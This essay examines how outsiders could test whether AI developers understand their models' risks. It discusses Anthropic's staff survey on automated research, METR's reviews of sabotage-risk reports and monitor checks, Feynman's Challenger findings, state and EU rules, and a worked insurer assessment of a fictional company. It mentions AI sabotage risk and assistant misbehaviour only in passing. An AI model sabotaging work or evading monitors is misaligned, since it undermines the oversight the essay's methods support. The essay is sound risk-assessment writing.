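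The CoBench score in the August report would be a good number for Anthropic's staff to forecast. CoBench measures how many past problems from Anthropic's own research a model can diagnose. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Staff could publish the score they expect from the next model and when they expect a model to reach 85%.

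Google DeepMind has published four versions of its safety framework since May 2024. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company says it estimated the possible harm from weapons misuse using published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement. It calls these estimates highly uncertain because there is so little historical data. Uncertain estimates can still be scored if the developer publishes them as ranges. The newest version of the framework, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), came out in April. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, considers it an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The update also merged misalignment and automated AI research into one risk area, so anyone comparing versions has to match the old categories to the new ones.

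In these documents, OpenAI publishes the most evidence about its forecast accuracy, and Anthropic publishes the most about its risk lists and changes of mind. Google DeepMind publishes the least. This ranking measures disclosure, and a developer could understand its system very well but publish little. Ranking their understanding would require asking every developer the same questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closest, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. A future round could include a short prediction test.

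### Checking a claim that rests on staff judgement

Anthropic's February report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model met that threshold.

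METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows how much a reviewer can learn from a survey's questionnaire. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and the results would have seemed unanimously reassuring.

Five of the 16 had first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic questioned only the people with worrying answers, so the follow-up could hardly have made the result look worse. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a negative. An accurate summary would have been that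 15 people eventually put the chance below 50% and one gave no clear answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, since the programmers in its earlier trial had misjudged it badly. Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because a model could speed up AI progress enormously without replacing everyone, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the research direction.

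METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but relied on different evidence. Its own tests suggested that the model wasn't capable enough, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. In a March review of the sabotage risk from the same model, METR (2026) also wrote that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. Public use provides good evidence about the model, but that evidence came after release, so it can't show that Anthropic knew the answer beforehand.

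METR recommended surveying more people, using neutral wording, describing how long each person had used the model, and letting them give any percentage. Allowing any percentage would also turn the survey into a prediction test, because the question already has a deadline. Suppose one employee says 2% and another says 40%, and three months later the model still can't do the job. Their squared errors are 0.0004 and 0.16, but both would have given the same answer on Anthropic's form. Scoring the predictions would require deciding in advance how to tell whether the model could do the job, which might also have prevented the confusion about thresholds.

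### Engineers, managers and the Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 Space Shuttle Challenger disaster. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

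NASA's managers had a baseline available from a safety officer who had reviewed nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found 121 failures, about 1 in 25. Feynman accepted that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but thought 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. The managers' estimate was about 4,000 times lower than the baseline, so they needed very strong evidence for it.

Challenger broke up on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is about 22% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and 0.025% if it is 1 in 100,000. A loss by then was therefore nearly 900 times as likely under the engineers' figure. NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights by the time it retired the fleet, or about 1 in 68.

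Feynman also used a test that takes a few minutes. In his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?*, he describes asking three engineers and their manager to write down, separately, the chance that an engine failure would prevent a shuttle from completing its flight. Two engineers answered about 1 in 200 and the third answered 1 in 300. The manager first wrote that he couldn't quantify it, then said 1 in 100,000 when Feynman pressed him.

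An assessor could ask an AI developer's engineers and managers to write down their estimates of the same risk. Scattered answers may only mean that the question is hard, but disagreement is more worrying when it follows rank. With six engineers and six managers, the chance that every engineer will give a higher estimate than every manager is only 1 in 924 if rank makes no difference. If this happens, the managers may have seen evidence that the engineers haven't, and the assessor should ask for it. If they have none, bad news probably isn't reaching the people who write the risk report.

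A survey is useful here only if its question is clear. If Anthropic's five dissenters really had misread the threshold, their first answers are better evidence about the survey than about the model. To check whether they had, an assessor would need the original answers and the follow-up messages, but METR received only summaries of the follow-ups.

Published disagreement is usually a good sign. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released their assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, with two critical reviews, one by another team at Anthropic and one by METR. Both reviewing teams accepted the overall level of risk but doubted parts of the argument, and Bowman and colleagues wrote that they didn't endorse every concern. Readers could see where informed people disagreed. The final version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists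 9 minor and 3 significant issues, down from 17 and 6 in an earlier version. The drop came partly from Anthropic fixing problems, but it also means the published reviews understate how much the two sides disagreed at first.

### What the law makes available

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may redact sensitive material from what they publish but must keep the unredacted version for five years, which could help an investigator establish what a developer believed at the time. Anthropic notes in its February report that it covers SB 53's specific requirements in separate documents,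 so an outsider should read those too.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). An Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

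SB 53 doesn't require developers to forecast test results or misbehaviour rates, or to compare earlier predictions with outcomes. Faster incident reports and annual audits don't add that requirement either, though an auditor could ask to see any forecasts that exist.

Developers can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have done so. Signatories agree to identify systemic risks, work out how each could cause harm, and estimate its probability and severity. But the code lets them express these estimates in words, so a rating such as "low" can be enough.

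The code calls for one real forecast. A developer that divides a risk into tiers should estimate when it expects to have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached, and it may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. It should also state the conditions under which its reasons for releasing a model would no longer hold. However, the code doesn't require anyone to score these estimates later. The full reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. A regulator could make the estimates much more useful by requiring developers to reprint the previous report's predictions in each new report, beside what happened.

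### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose an insurer is deciding whether to cover Elm, a fictional company that sells a coding assistant. The insurer pays for three days of an assessor's time, and Elm agrees to share some private records.

| Task | Records requested | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Check dates | File histories for all the records below | 3 |
| Score forecasts of test results | 40 yes/no forecasts from two releases, with reasons | 4 |
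| Score forecasts of misbehaviour | Forecast and real rates, and the graders that produced them | 3 |
| Mark the risk list | The list at release and 18 incidents from the next six months | 6 |
| Review how Elm handled incidents | Dates of each failure, its discovery and its fix | 4 |
| Question staff and write up | Written estimates from six engineers and six managers | 4 |
| **Total** | | **24** |

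The six hours for the risk list allow two people to spend three hours each marking it separately. The assessor also reuses two requests that METR made to Anthropic in 2025, for information on how the company had checked that its monitors were accurate and on whether any employee had made a whistleblowing complaint about the risk report or the evidence behind it.

Elm's forecasts of test results have a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.21 for a trend line, which gives a skill score of 0.24. The difference of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.02, so it probably isn't luck. For misbehaviour rates, Elm's median error is 1.5, compared with 1.9 for assuming that nothing had changed. Elm's risk list precisely named 7 of the 18 incidents, while an outside language model's list named 4. But after two of Elm's five fixes, the same failures came back. The engineers' and managers' estimates overlap,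 so there is no sign that they differ by rank.

To combine these results, the assessor has to judge how likely each would be for a developer that understands its system and for one that doesn't:

- **Forecasts:** 60% of developers that understand their systems would do this well, and 20% of the others, a ratio of 3.
- **Risk list:** 50% and 25%, a ratio of 2.
- **Fixes:** 30% and 60%, a ratio of one half, which counts against Elm.

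If the first two measures are independent, the assessor can multiply 3 by 2 to get 6. Starting from even odds, that would make it 86% likely that Elm understands its system. But "independent" has a strict meaning here. Among developers that understand their systems, those with good forecasts must be no more likely than the rest to have a good risk list, and the same must hold among developers that don't. The general formula is

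combined ratio = P(both results | understands) / P(both results | doesn't understand)

If forecasts and risk lists are independent, the combined ratio is (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.25) = 0.30/0.05 = 6. But if many developers without much understanding copy both from careful records of their last model, half of those that forecast well might also have a good risk list, instead of a quarter. The ratio would then be 0.30 / (0.2 × 0.5) = 3, the same as for the forecasts alone, so the risk list would add no evidence.

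The assessor can't tell which case is closer to the truth, so the combined ratio is somewhere between 3 and 6. If the failed fixes are separate evidence, they halve the ratio to between 1.5 and 3, so Elm is 60% to 75% likely to understand its system. The inputs are guesses, because nobody has measured how often developers of either sort get these results. Still, writing the guesses down lets the insurer see which one matters and change it.

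The insurer should also look at each score separately, because an average would hide that Elm seems to know how its assistant usually behaves but not how to stop it from misbehaving. An obvious condition for the policy is therefore that Elm must test each fix on copies of the original incident and share the results.

If Elm had lost its risk list, the assessor should mark that result as missing, because guessing it would repeat Anthropic's mistake with the survey. But a refusal to share an existing list is some evidence that the list is bad, since developers with bad lists have more reason to refuse.

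### How a developer could game several measures

Precise coverage helps expose padded lists, and a regulator can watch for developers that overestimate every danger to avoid a harsher penalty. Developers can also mislead an assessor by choosing what the assessor sees.

A developer could choose easy questions. A baseline helps expose this afterwards, but the assessor can prevent it by drawing questions at random from the full list of planned tests.

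A developer could also publish mostly its successes. Suppose it makes 20 yes/no forecasts by tossing a coin and gets 10 right. If it publishes 8 of those and one miss, it will appear to be right 89% of the time. To prevent this, the developer should send an outsider a numbered list of all its forecasts, or a hash of the list, before it knows the results. The assessor then counts every withheld forecast as wrong, which gives 8 out of 20, or 40%. If some forecasts are too sensitive to publish, a trusted reviewer can check them privately. METR did something similar in 2025 when it read the unredacted version of Anthropic's pilot report and confirmed that the redactions were reasonable.

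Developers can also select among outside reviews. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of the February report but didn't use it. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants to stop granting general vetoes and let developers restrict only sensitive details. A developer can also select earlier, by deciding which reports to send for review, though a fixed schedule of reviews would remove that choice. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but, according to Mowshowitz, did not.

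Changes to a measurement between the forecast and the check are harder to police, because many of them are improvements. Anthropic reworded its risk thresholds between February and August. Mowshowitz found most of the changes reasonable but worried that the threshold for new biological weapons had become narrower, since it now considers only whether a model could substitute for scarce human expertise. As with OpenAI's graders, the safeguard is for the developer to report one round of results under both the old and new versions.

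The most effective trick is to look less carefully for incidents, because this can improve several scores at once. Suppose Elm searches for incidents mainly where its risk list tells it to look. It finds 6 of the 7 that the list precisely named, but only 2 of the other 11. Its precise coverage rises from 39% (7 of 18) to 75% (6 of 8). Fewer failures seem to come back after a fix, and a forecast of few incidents looks more accurate. An assessor who multiplied these ratios would count one weakness as three successes. The assessor should therefore check Elm's log against incidents that outsiders have recorded before scoring anything that depends on the log.
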